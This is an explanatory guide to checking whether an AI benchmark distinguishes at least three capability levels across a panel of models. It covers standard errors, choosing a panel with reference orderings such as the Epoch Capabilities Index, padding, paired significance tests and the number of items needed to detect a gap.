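# Checking whether a benchmark separates at least three capability levels across a panel of models

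## What does it mean for a benchmark to separate three capability levels?

An AI benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks and a rule for scoring them. Researchers use it to measure what models can do, and often to compare them. The comparison works only if models of different ability get different scores. On many benchmarks they don't, because every model solves nearly all the tasks or almost none, or because the scores are so close that rerunning the models could change their order. An evaluator can check for this problem by running a varied set of models on the benchmark and counting how many levels of ability the scores distinguish. Three is a reasonable minimum, for reasons explained below.

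An *item* is one scored task or question. Some benchmarks consist of written questions. Others are environments in which a model acts over many steps, for instance by editing files and running commands, and each task counts as an item. A *run* is one complete attempt by one model at all the items. The model works inside a *harness*, the software that supplies its prompts, tools and memory and limits its retries. In the simplest case, a model's *score* is the share of items it gets right. The *panel* is the set of models that an evaluator runs to test the benchmark itself.

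Every score range has a *floor* and a *ceiling*, the regions at the bottom and top where models of different ability get nearly the same score. Evaluators call a benchmark "saturated" when the strongest models have reached its ceiling. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, warns that benchmarks that are too easy or too hard do not help compare models.

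An item separates two models when one answers it correctly and the other does not. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026) counts these separations for twelve models on 406 questions about Indian financial regulation. If k of the twelve models answer an item correctly, it separates k(12 − k) of the 66 possible pairs. An item that all twelve solve separates no pairs, one that eleven solve separates 11, and one that six solve separates 36, the most possible. On this benchmark, 134 items, a third of the total, accounted for 68.9% of all separations. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) uses the same idea in a formal model, in which an item discriminates best among the strongest models when its difficulty is close to their ability, and less well once it or closely related items have leaked into training data. According to *STEM* (2025), several popular benchmarks contain items that are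 too easy or too hard for models across a wide range of ability.

An even split doesn't prove that an item is good, though, because twelve models guessing at a true-or-false question would also divide roughly six and six.

### A score is an estimate

A benchmark score depends partly on chance, because a model may answer the same question differently on different attempts and because the benchmark could have included other questions of the same kind. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions as a random draw from a large unseen pool of similar questions. The observed score is then an estimate of the model's average over the whole pool, which is the quantity of interest.

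The *standard error* is the typical size of the miss. For items marked right or wrong it follows in two steps. If a model answers a share p of the pool correctly, its result on one randomly drawn item is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and the variance of that result is p(1 − p). Averaging n independent items divides the variance by n. The standard error is the square root:

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

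If a model gets 50% on 25 items, the standard error of its score is √(0.25/25) = 0.10, or 10 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, so it runs from about 30% to 70%. With sixteen times as many items (400), the standard error is √(0.25/400) = 0.025, and the interval is a quarter as wide, from about 45% to 55%.

Some evaluations use samples smaller than 25. Prime Intellect, a company whose software runs models through evaluation environments, defaults to five examples with three attempts at each. That is a sensible way to check whether an environment works, but it is less informative than testing fifteen different items, because extra attempts average out the model's inconsistency but not the luck of which five items were chosen. In an example of Miller's, where the model's chance of answering an item correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1, repeated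 attempts can remove at most two thirds of the variance. Under those assumptions, five items with three attempts each give a standard error of about 17 points, while the naive formula with n = 15 gives 13.

The formula has two other weaknesses. It assumes that items are independent, but many benchmarks ask several questions about one passage or translate one question into several languages. For DROP, a reading test with several questions per passage, Miller found that the standard error tripled once he accounted for the grouping, so the test is only as precise as one with about a ninth as many independent questions. The formula also fails for scores at or near 0% or 100%. If a model gets 25 out of 25, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that the score has no uncertainty. The Wilson interval handles such cases better, and here it runs from about 87% to 100%.

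Evaluators who care only about the exact questions in a benchmark can ignore the uncertainty that comes from sampling those questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (February 2026), from the US standards institute NIST, calls performance on the fixed questions "benchmark accuracy" and performance on the wider pool of similar questions "generalized accuracy". Generalized accuracy is more uncertain, and NIST notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Claims about capability nearly always concern the wider pool, so the larger uncertainty is the right one to use when counting levels.

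Even a very large benchmark does not necessarily show that each model in its ranking is at a different capability level. In *evalci*, Chandrahas (2026) reanalysed published scores of nine models on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test with 14,042 questions. The scores ran from 69.4% to 89.9%, with standard errors of 0.4 points or less. After a correction for the number of comparisons, three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models (0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points) were too small to distinguish from noise. Chandrahas had only total scores and used a cautious test, so item-by-item data might have distinguished some of these gaps from noise.

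### Three meanings of "capability level"

"Capability level" has at least three meanings in writing about AI evaluation, and a benchmark can separate levels well under one meaning and poorly under another.

A capability level can mean a group of models identified from their benchmark scores, so nobody has to decide beforehand which models belong together. Each level is then one step in a chain of models in which each beats the next by more than noise would explain.

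A benchmark can separate three levels even if its scores don't form three clusters. A chain of three levels requires only that the differences between them be large compared with the measurement error, whereas clustering algorithms look for natural groups with gaps between them. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) applied three such algorithms to 409 models, and all three selected two groups: 302 mostly earlier models with a mean of 13.7 on a composite index, and 107 newer ones with a mean of 37.1. The underlying benchmarks may still resolve more than two levels, just as a tape measure can distinguish many heights among people whose heights form no neat clusters.

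In a second usage, capability levels are groups that evaluators have reason to rank before they see any scores. *Benchmark²* (Qian, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses eleven models from four families and assumes that within a family, the model with more parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) is stronger. Its results support this on average. Across 15 benchmarks, the Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters averaged 32.6%, 51.4% and 63.4%. Size is a much poorer guide between families. The newer Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters averaged 64.3%, slightly above the largest of those Qwen2.5 models. An evaluator who sorted the whole panel by size would have put these two models in the wrong groups and might have blamed the benchmark for the mismatch.

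"Capability level" can also describe what a model can do, as when an evaluator rates it at the level of a novice, a practitioner or an expert. Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for security risks, sets out one procedure in *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*. The evaluator sorts tasks by difficulty and calculates the model's success rate at each difficulty. The model's capability level is the difficulty at which that rate falls below a threshold fixed in advance, such as 10%. This level depends on the tasks and the threshold, and an evaluator can find it by testing a single model.

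The levels in this check come from differences between the models' scores, so they don't show whether a model is a "novice" or an "expert". Suppose three models score 12%, 20% and 31% on 400 hard programming tasks. The gaps are large enough to count as three levels, but all three models may still be worse than a competent professional. Equally, every model could be at expert standard with no two of them distinguishable. Prior knowledge about the models serves as a cross-check. If a benchmark separates three levels but places the small member of a model family above the large one, something other than general ability may be driving the scores.

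A benchmark can have tasks labeled easy, medium and hard and still place every model in the panel at the same capability level. This happens if all the models solve the easy and medium tasks and fail the hard ones.

### Why three and not two

A benchmark can easily separate two capability levels without separating three. Suppose an environment requires a model to first issue its commands in an unusual format, and everything after that is simple. Models that manage the format score around 95%, and the rest score around 5%. Any statistical test would detect that gap. But all hundred items in the environment measure only whether a model can manage the format, so the scores don't distinguish a good model from a better one among those that can.

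A third level requires a model that is reliably better than some model below it and reliably worse than some model above it. A benchmark with a single hurdle rarely produces this pattern. It arises when the items differ in difficulty, or when models succeed on them at different rates, so that scores rise gradually with ability. Comparisons of models depend on this gradual rise, and it takes at least three levels to show it.

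Separating a third level also requires more items. Suppose three models would score 30%, 50% and 70% over the whole pool of items, and for simplicity that their observed scores match those values exactly. On 25 items, the 40-point gap between the top and bottom models is about three times its standard error, so they separate. The middle model is 20 points from each neighbour, only about one and a half standard errors, so it can't be separated from either and the evaluator sees only two levels. On 400 items, the same 20-point gaps are nearly six standard errors, and all three levels separate. (These figures treat the models' errors as independent, which is a rough and usually pessimistic assumption when models answer the same items.) In general, adding a third level within the same range of scores halves the gaps. Because the standard error shrinks only with the square root of n, separating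 models half as far apart takes about four times as many items.

Three is not an official threshold. The closest published convention comes from the measurement of people. Fisher (2007), in *Rating Scale Instrument Quality Criteria*, grades questionnaires by how many statistically distinct strata of respondents they separate: two or fewer is poor, two to three fair, three to four good, and more than five excellent. Fisher based these grades on the research literature and his own long experience, and intended them for rating scales. Winsteps' *Reliability and separation of measures*, a manual page for a test-analysis program, gives an even looser criterion, that a test should divide its sample into "enough levels for your purpose", and describes its own guidelines as tentative.

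Guidance for AI evaluations does not appear to set how many capability levels a benchmark should separate, so three is a working rule. The UK AI Security Institute's *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard*, written for people building new tests of autonomous AI, calls for tasks that are hard for current models but possible in theory, ideally with adjustable difficulty. Its passage on difficulty does not mention a number of levels. Three is a low bar when the models on the panel vary widely in capability. A benchmark may separate a tiny model, a mid-sized one and a leading one without being able to rank any two leading models, and a buyer choosing between two leading models needs to know how they compare.

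### When the check is worth doing

OpenAI's guidance on third-party evaluations sorts the claims that evaluations test into three kinds: that a model has a certain capability, that its safeguards withstand an attack, and that models compare in a certain way under equivalent conditions. The three-level check matters for comparisons. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, also treats relative capability assessments as a separate category, alongside simulations of specific threats and tests of the "bottleneck" skills a threat would require.

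A team choosing a model for a job needs to know whether a higher score reflects a better model. Someone tracking progress needs a benchmark that can still register improvement in next year's models, and a benchmark with only one hurdle can't do that once models clear it. The developer of a new environment perhaps has the most to gain, because a bad result found early can be addressed while the tasks are still easy to change. In each case, the finding applies to the benchmark as run with a given harness and panel, and allowing more retries or using different models can change it.

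The check is unnecessary for other purposes. Suppose a laboratory wants to know whether a model can carry out one dangerous step of a cyberattack without help, and will restrict the model if it can. The laboratory only needs to know whether the model is above or below one threshold. If every model in the panel fails, the test separates no two models, but the laboratory still has its answer. Some benchmarks are also meant to document how models handle a whole field. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* found that covering a field and discriminating between systems are different aims, and that expert effort on questions every competent model answers correctly helps only with coverage.

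A pass/fail test does need evidence that its tasks can be solved. A panel that fails every task produces the same results whether the models lack the ability or the tasks are broken. Irregular's *Best Practices for Evaluations and Evaluation Suites* recommends that each evaluation have a known, well-defined solution, so that someone can confirm that success was possible.

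## Which models should be in the panel?

How many capability levels a benchmark separates depends partly on the panel. Near-identical models will get near-identical scores on any benchmark, so a narrow panel can make a good benchmark fail the three-level check. A poor benchmark can pass if the panel includes a model so weak that it would come last on almost any test. An evaluator therefore needs to choose the panel for reasons other than the number of levels it yields.

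### Known-groups validation

Psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement, has a standard procedure for this problem called *known-groups validation*. Researchers choose groups that they already know differ in the trait a test is meant to measure, then check whether the scores reflect that difference.

The researchers state their predictions first, and may predict no difference. *Tool for Nursing Acuity Measurement*, which tests a scale for how much nursing care patients need, predicted higher basic-care scores in a combined medicine and stroke unit than in a heart ward, where patients tend to be younger and more mobile. It also predicted that stroke patients at two hospitals would score the same. If their scores had differed, the scale might have been picking up differences between the hospitals. Some studies predict the size of a gap as well as its direction. *Cross-cultural adaptation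 and psychometric validation of the Chichewa (Malawi) PedsQL™ 4.0*, which tests a quality-of-life questionnaire for children, expected a moderate to large difference between sick and healthy children.

The procedure can also be used to count levels. *Psychometric evaluation of the Korean version of the Diabetes Symptom Checklist-Revised* compared symptom scores across four groups of diabetes patients, grouped by severity of depression. The average score was 1.50 for patients with no depression, 2.29 for mild, 4.00 for moderate and 8.31 for severe. The averages rose in the expected order, but the statistical tests didn't separate the "none" and "mild" groups, so those two counted as one level, making three in total.

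To apply this to AI, an evaluator sorts the panel into expected levels using a *reference ordering*, a ranking of the models by ability based on evidence other than the benchmark being tested. An expected level may have only two models, compared with 37 patients in the smallest group of the diabetes study, so one unusual model can distort the result. Researchers also have no agreed way of ranking AI models, and each available ordering has its own weaknesses.

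### Combined indices

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which merges scores from many benchmarks into one number per model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. Each model m has a capability C, and each benchmark b has a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

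score(m, b) = σ( α_b (C_m − D_b) )

where σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how fast scores rise around that point. A computer then finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known scores at once. The original analysis fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Because many models have taken several of the same benchmarks, the index can compare two models that never took the same one. The units are arbitrary: Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

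A model's overall index score doesn't show which subjects it is better or worse at. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than the index predicts on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and several did worse on GeoBench, which involves images. The order of two leading models can also depend on the subject. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the general index but trails by 164 to 167 on the software engineering version. The software version is the better reference for a new programming environment.

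The index is also less certain for weak models. Epoch tests leading models first, and according to a comment alongside Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, its coverage of smaller models is less complete. In the 1 September 2026 data, the 90% interval is 63 to 99 for the tiny Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B and 159 to 164 for GPT-5.6 Sol, which is near the top.

The ordering is circular if the index includes the benchmark under test, because the benchmark's own scores then help produce the ranking used to check it. Epoch AI publishes the code, so an evaluator can refit the index without that benchmark. Benchmarks that resemble the one under test are harder to deal with. If questions from older maths benchmarks leaked into training data, and a new maths benchmark reuses similar questions, the new benchmark and the index may agree because they share this flaw. One remedy is to base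 the ordering on benchmarks in other subjects. Epoch found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories, so such an ordering is less precise but still useful.

### Sizes, releases and tiers

Models from the same family can be ordered by size, without relying on benchmark scores. *STEM* uses eight Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 235 billion parameters. Large differences in size predict scores well. On all six benchmarks in the study, the models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters had the three lowest scores, in order of size.

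Small differences in size are a less reliable guide to capability. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 44.4% and the 14-billion one 39.9%. *STEM* treats such reversals as a sign that models memorised test questions, but chance is a simpler explanation. The scores match a 198-question version of GPQA, where the gap would be nine questions, less than one standard error of the difference. *STEM* applies the same reasoning to individual items, and marks 65.85% of GPQA questions as abnormal because the models' answers don't switch once from wrong to right as size increases. But GPQA questions have four options, so if all eight models guessed at random, about 85% of items would fail this test without any memorisation.

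"Size" can be ambiguous. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each piece of text, and it scored below the 8-billion-parameter model on the MATH benchmark. Few recent families come in enough sizes for this method, and the developers of leading commercial models rarely publish parameter counts. The Qwen3 series is also well below the frontier, as its 235-billion-parameter model scores about 140 on the ECI, while the best model in the September data scores 162.

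Successive releases from one developer can extend the ordering to the frontier, but a newer release isn't always better. The March, May and June 2025 versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 144.6, 143.0 and 145.8 on the ECI, with overlapping intervals. Grok 4.20, which xAI released in February 2026, scored 152.1, while Grok 4.3 Beta scored 149.2 two months later. Release dates are even less reliable for ordering models from different developers. Mistral Medium 3.5, from April 2026, scores about the same as OpenAI's o1, from December 2024.

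Some evaluators assign models to tiers from metadata, such as release date and place in the developer's product range, without looking at scores. This avoids circularity but can put very different models together. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?*, tested 79 models for imagination and for hallucination, meaning unsupported invention. They placed 21 models in a "frontier" tier and 58 in a "comparison" tier. The frontier tier includes GPT-4.1 nano, the smallest model in its line, and the comparison tier includes o3, which is 16 points higher on the ECI. (The gap may have been smaller in the experiment, because Tang and colleagues switched reasoning modes off.)

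The two tiers did not separate on either trait. The tiers may have been poorly chosen, or there may be no real difference between them, since newer models aren't necessarily more imaginative. The benchmark's imprecision probably contributed too. Tang and colleagues tried seven rules for assigning models to tiers without using their scores, and none produced a reliable separation. Item-by-item tests of imagination distinguished only 54 of 1,653 pairs of models.

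The ECI is the most practical starting point for most panels because it covers many developers and includes frontier models. Size and release order within a family are a useful check on it if the models are far apart.

### An example panel

Suppose an evaluator in September 2026 is building an environment to compare models ranging from cheap, widely used ones to those near the frontier. The following panel has three expected levels about 10 ECI points apart, which is roughly nine months of progress at the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year.

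| Expected level | Model | Developer | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 161.6 | 158.9–164.7 |
| Upper | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 161.1 | 158.7–164.4 |
| Middle | Gemini 3 Flash | Google DeepMind | 151.7 | 150.5–153.4 |
| Middle | Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot | 151.0 | 149.4–152.6 |
| Middle | Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 150.0 | 148.0–152.7 |
| Lower | GPT-5 nano | OpenAI | 141.1 | 136.9–143.0 |
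| Lower | Gemini 2.5 Flash (June 2025) | Google DeepMind | 140.5 | 137.6–142.1 |

The intervals overlap within each level but not between levels. Of the 21 pairs, 16 cross a level, so the benchmark should separate them if it is precise enough. The other five pairs are models of similar ability, which serve the same purpose as the stroke patients at the two hospitals. Some of them may still differ on a specialised benchmark, but large gaps within every level would suggest that the scores reflect something other than general ability.

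Each level needs at least two models. With only one, the evaluator couldn't tell whether a low score came from a lack of ability or from another problem, such as refusing the tasks or mishandling the required format. The middle level has a third model as a spare because both comparisons between adjacent levels depend on that level. If all the upper models came from Anthropic and all the lower ones from OpenAI, a gap between levels could just as well be a gap between developers. To reduce this risk, three developers in this panel each supply models at two levels.

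Six models are enough to put two at each of three levels, and nine allow three at each. Each extra model requires another full run and adds comparisons to correct for. Six models form 15 pairs, and nine form 36.

The top of the panel goes out of date quickly. Epoch AI notes that GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and that the second-longest lead, o1's, lasted a little over three months. On 1 September 2026, the two upper models in the table were within 1.5 points of the leader. By 11 November, Claude Fable 5.2 had set the record at 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The panel therefore needs a date, and its ECI scores should all come from one edition of the index. Scores can shift whenever Epoch refits the index with new data, and Epoch has also moved to a different statistical model (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to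 use a Bayesian model*).

The evaluator should also record each model's settings, because they can affect its ranking. The blogger thezvi points out in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Fable 5.2 leads Artificial Analysis's composite index at its maximum reasoning effort but ties with its rivals one setting lower.

### Padding and the range of use

An evaluator whose benchmark shows only two levels can often get a third by adding a tiny model to the panel. This *padding* raises the number of levels without improving the benchmark.

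The Qwen3 scores on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, show how easily this happens. The six models with 4 billion parameters or more scored between 87.8% and 94.4%, the 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 75.4%, and the 0.6-billion one scored 59.6%. Suppose an evaluator observed these scores on only 200 such problems, used the independent-error approximation, and counted a gap as real if it exceeded 1.96 standard errors. The six larger models would then form two levels. Adding the 1.7-billion-parameter model would make three, and adding the 0.6-billion one as well would make four. Of the 56 possible three-model panels, only eight show three levels, and each of those includes at least one of the two smallest models.

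Known-groups studies of people can have the same weakness. *Psychometric properties of modified MOS social support survey 5-item (MSSS-5-item)* describes a version of the method that compares people who are extremely high on a trait with people who are extremely low. A test that separates these two groups may still not distinguish people in the middle, where most comparisons may fall.

Whether a weak model counts as padding depends on what the benchmark is for. The 1.7-billion-parameter model belongs in the panel if the benchmark compares models small enough to run on a phone, but not if its users will be choosing among large commercial models. The Frontier Model Forum describes another use, in which a developer compares a new model with an older one it has already judged safe. Most of the models in that panel should be close to the older model in ability.

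The benchmark also has to be sensitive across the intended range. The post *A benchmark is a sensor* uses a toy model built on ECI data to estimate how precisely a score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced maths problems, measures a model's ability. A score of 50% places a model on the ECI to within about 0.75 points, but a score of 95% only to within about 4. The post cautions against relying on the exact curves, but S-shaped curves generally lose precision near the ceiling. Published scores on similar benchmarks can also show whether weaker models are likely to score near zero. In data from Epoch AI, GPT-5 nano solved 8% of an earlier FrontierMath set, so the lower level of the example panel would have little room to show differences on problems that hard.

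The evaluator should write down the panel, the expected levels and the intended range of use before running any models. Otherwise, they could too easily drop a model that breaks the expected order, or add one that supplies a missing level, and justify the choice afterward. The panel should also exclude models that helped to select the items. Recounting the levels with each model left out in turn can show whether the result depends on a single model, but it can't reveal which models the evaluator tried and discarded.

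### When the scores disagree with the reference ordering

A benchmark may fail to separate two models that the reference ordering places at different levels. This doesn't contradict the ordering, because the benchmark may have too few items, or both models may score at its floor or ceiling. Similarly, the diabetes questionnaire didn't separate no depression from mild depression.

A reversal, in which the supposedly weaker model scores higher, needs more investigation. The evaluator should first check whether the gap is larger than the benchmark's noise. The gap in the GPQA reversal between the two Qwen3 models was not. The reference ordering also has errors. Thinking Machines released Inkling and Inkling-Small in July 2026, and the smaller model scores higher on the ECI (150.2 against 148.7). Their intervals overlap so much that a benchmark could reasonably rank them either way.

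If the reversal is too large for either explanation, the pattern across the panel may help identify the cause. If both Anthropic models in the example panel did better than expected on a programming environment, specialisation would be a plausible reason, given how Claude models did on SWE-bench Verified. If only GPT-5.6 Sol fell to the bottom, the evaluator should check its transcripts for refusals, formatting errors or signs that the harness doesn't suit it. If both upper models scored below both lower ones, a scoring bug would be more likely than a 20-point error in the index.

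## When is the gap between two models real, and when does it matter?

To count capability levels, an evaluator first compares the models in pairs, checking whether each gap in scores is larger than noise would produce and whether it is large enough to matter to someone using the models. The answers can differ. A 10-point gap on 50 items may be noise, while a one-point gap on 12,000 items may be almost certainly real but too small to affect anyone's choice.

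### Comparing models item by item

The simplest comparison treats the two scores as independent estimates, which wastes information if both models attempted the same items. When a benchmark happens to include many hard items, both scores fall, and much of that drop cancels out in the difference between them.

To benefit from this, the evaluator subtracts one model's score from the other's on each item. For items marked right or wrong, the result D is +1 if only model A is right, −1 if only model B is right, and 0 otherwise. The average of D over all N items is the *paired difference*. It equals the gap between the two overall scores, but its standard error takes account of how the models' results move together:

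Var(D) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

SE = √( Var(D) / N )

When the models tend to succeed and fail on the same items, the covariance is large, which makes the standard error smaller.

Suppose two models attempt 50 items, with these results:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 20 | 10 |
| **A wrong** | 2 | 18 |

Model A scores 60% and model B 44% on the same 50 items, a gap of 16 points. Their scores differ on 12 items, so the variance of the per-item difference D is 12/50 − 0.16² = 0.214, and the standard error of the gap is √(0.214/50), or 6.5 points. Treating the scores as independent would give a standard error of 9.9 points. The gap is therefore about 2.4 standard errors with pairing and 1.6 without it.

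Pairing usually improves precision about as much as doubling the number of items. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, analysed more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the standard error of the paired difference is typically about the same as that of a single model's score. If the scores were independent, it would be 1.4 times as large. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, found that the unpaired formula required a median of 2.15 times as many items as the paired one across 40 comparisons. Miller calculates that pairing reduces the variance by a third when the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, but his own formula gives a half, which agrees with the other results.

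### McNemar's test and the paired bootstrap

For right/wrong items, the standard paired test is McNemar's. It uses only the items on which the models disagree, which in the example are the 10 that only A solved and the 2 that only B solved. If the models were equally able, each of these 12 items would be as likely to favour A as B, like a coin toss. The exact version of the test calculates how often 12 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 10 to 2, in either direction:

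p = 2 × (1 + 12 + 66) / 2¹² = 0.039

The numbers in brackets are the ways to get zero, one or two tails in 12 tosses. Since 0.039 is below the conventional threshold of 0.05, A is significantly better than B by this test. If one item had gone the other way, the split would have been 9 to 3 and the difference would not have been significant (p = 0.15). The gap of 2.4 standard errors corresponds to a smaller p-value, about 0.015, but that relies on a normal approximation, which is unreliable with so few disagreements.

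The same test can compare two versions of a benchmark. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) changed "are there" to "are visible" in the questions of *DecoyCount*, a benchmark that asks models to count objects in images. Gemini 3.8 Flash's score rose from 32.9% to 39.6%. With the new wording, 246 wrong answers became right and 135 right answers became wrong. A split this uneven would occur by chance about once in 70 million tries.

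McNemar's test doesn't work for graded scores, such as essays marked from 0 to 1. For these, an evaluator can use a *paired bootstrap*. Suppose two models each write ten essays on the same topics. Model A's mark minus model B's is +0.3 on two topics, +0.2 on two, +0.1 on two, 0 on two and −0.1 on two, for an average of 0.10. The evaluator draws ten topics at random from these ten with replacement, so some can appear more than once and others not at all, and keeps both models' marks for each topic together. The evaluator records the average difference and repeats the draw thousands of times. The middle 95% of these averages form a confidence interval, here from 0.01 to 0.19. Because the interval excludes zero, the evaluator counts A as better.

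Ten items are too few to trust this result. A paired t-test, which adjusts for small samples, gives p = 0.06 on the same data. With a few hundred items, the choice of test matters much less. In Kotawala's simulations with 500 right/wrong items, every method he tried had a false-positive rate within about one percentage point of the intended 5%. When he simulated a real difference that the tests should detect 80% of the time, the bootstrap typically detected it 79% of the time and the exact McNemar test 76%.

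When a gap is borderline, the choice of test can decide whether it counts as significant. On HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, Gemma-7B beat Llama-3-8B by 0.46 points over 10,042 items. The approximate McNemar test gives p = 0.049 and the exact one gives p = 0.054. An evaluator who chose between them after seeing the scores could report whichever result they preferred, so evaluators need to fix the test and its error rate in advance.

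Evaluators can also check their procedure by comparing a model with itself. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes such a null test, in which two samples from the same model go through the full analysis. If these comparisons come out significant much more often than 5% of the time, the analysis is flawed.

### Why overlapping intervals are a poor test

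Readers of charts tend to count two models as different only if their 95% confidence intervals don't overlap, which is a much stricter rule than a 5% test. Suppose the two scores are independent and each has a standard error of s. Each interval extends 1.96s either side of its score, so the intervals separate only when the gap exceeds 3.92s. The standard error of the difference is √2 × s, so a test needs a gap of only 1.96 × √2 × s, or 2.77s. Any gap between 2.77s and 3.92s is significant even though the intervals overlap. The overlap rule has a false-positive rate of about 0.6%, but it misses many real differences.

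The overlap rule does even worse when both models attempt the same items, because it ignores pairing. At a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference is s, so a gap of 1.96s is significant, half of what the rule requires. In the 50-item example, the intervals run from 46% to 74% and from 30% to 58%, an overlap of 11 points, yet McNemar's test separates the models.

A single error bar per model can't be right for every comparison on a leaderboard. Wang points out that a benchmark may measure a small difference between two similar models precisely, while its estimate of the gap between either of them and an unrelated model is far noisier. Developers can avoid this problem by publishing item-by-item results, which let anyone calculate the right standard error for any pair.

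### How many items does a gap need?

An evaluator planning a benchmark needs to know how large a gap it will reliably detect. If the true gap equals the significance threshold of 1.96 standard errors, the observed gap will fall below that threshold half the time. The probability of detecting a real difference is the test's *power*, and the usual target is 80%. To reach 80% power, the true gap must be at least 2.80 standard errors, which is 0.84 above the threshold.

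The standard error is the standard deviation of D divided by √N. Setting the gap equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for N gives the required number of items:

N* = ( (z_significance + z_power) × SD(D) / gap )²

Here the two z values are 1.96 and 0.84. Solving for the gap instead gives the *minimum detectable gap* for a benchmark of a given size:

minimum detectable gap = (z_significance + z_power) × SD(D) / √N

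By Wang's rule of thumb, SD(D) is about 0.5 for models that score near 50%. That gives these approximate figures:

| Items | Minimum detectable gap |
|---|---|
| 25 | 28 points |
| 100 | 14 points |
| 400 | 7 points |
| 1,600 | 3.5 points |
| 10,000 | 1.4 points |

These are for one pair. A panel involves many pairs, and correcting for that raises the number of items further.

Some pairs are much easier to separate than the rule suggests. Kotawala examined the ten highest-scoring models on MMLU-Pro, a knowledge and reasoning test with 12,032 questions, in the Open LLM Leaderboard's public results. The second and third models were 1.73 points apart, and N* for that gap was 778 items. The fifth and sixth were 1.88 points apart, but N* was 5,787 items. N* was larger for the fifth and sixth because they disagreed on 3,134 questions, which made their gap much noisier, while the second and third,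 whose names suggest they are closely related, disagreed on only 360. An evaluator should therefore estimate SD(D) from a pilot run with models like those in the panel.

The evalci library by Chandrahas can do the calculation and has a simulation mode for models whose results are correlated. Some general-purpose calculators are easier to misuse. For two models that score 65% and 60% with a correlation of 0.3, the correct N* is 1,028. Kotawala shows that users of three common tools or formulas get 515 if they take the natural shortcut of multiplying the unpaired answer by one minus the correlation. The shortcut leaves out one of the two models' variances, so it halves the number of items for any close comparison.

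The evaluator also needs to fix the number of items, N, before starting. Someone who tests after every batch of items and stops at the first p-value below 0.05 will find many false differences. Some methods allow continuous checking, but in Kotawala's analysis of MMLU-Pro they roughly doubled the required number of items.

### How many published gaps pass?

Kotawala summarises each comparison with a *resolution ratio*, q = N/N*, where N is the number of items in the benchmark and N* is the number needed to detect a gap of the observed size with 80% power. A ratio of 1 or more means the benchmark has enough items. This is a stricter standard than significance, since a gap of 1.96 standard errors, which is just significant at the 5% level, has a ratio of only (1.96/2.80)² = 0.49. In the 50-item example, N* is 66 and q is 0.76, even though the difference was significant under McNemar's test.

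He applied this standard to five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on four tests from the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard. Of the 40 comparisons, 11 had a ratio below 1. The size of the gap explained most of the pattern:

| Gap | Comparisons | q below 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 points | 7 | 7 |
| 2 to 5 points | 10 | 4 |
| Over 5 points | 23 | 0 |

Among the MMLU-Pro top ten, a benchmark of this size could easily have missed four of the nine gaps between neighbouring models if the true gaps are as small as the measured ones. This doesn't mean that the four pairs are tied, and one of the four gaps, between the eighth and ninth models, was still significant at p = 0.008. The models are old and mostly weak by current standards, but the problem also appears with stronger ones. In a small test that included GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, 1,350 items were too few to reliably detect a 2.8-point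 gap like the one measured between DeepSeek-V3.2 and Llama 4 Maverick.

Statisticians have long objected to calculating power from an observed gap. Kotawala cites Hoenig and Heisey's 2001 criticism of researchers who use such calculations to argue about whether an effect is real. The calculation can't help with that question because it only restates the p-value on another scale. Kotawala accepts that q carries no more information than the p-value for a single pair, but says he uses it to describe how large a benchmark would need to be to detect a gap of the observed size, not to decide which model is better.

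The observed gap is still an unreliable input to N*, though that is a fair defence of the purpose. On Winogrande, a test of pronoun interpretation, two models disagreed on 241 items, but their total scores differed by only one. The resulting N* was about 2.4 million, and a few different answers would have changed it enormously. When Kotawala resampled the items for the seven closest pairs, the ratio stayed clearly below 1 for only four. It is safer to decide before the test what size of gap matters and calculate N* for that gap. The ratio then describes the benchmark's precision and doesn't depend on chance variation in one result.

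### Items that come in groups

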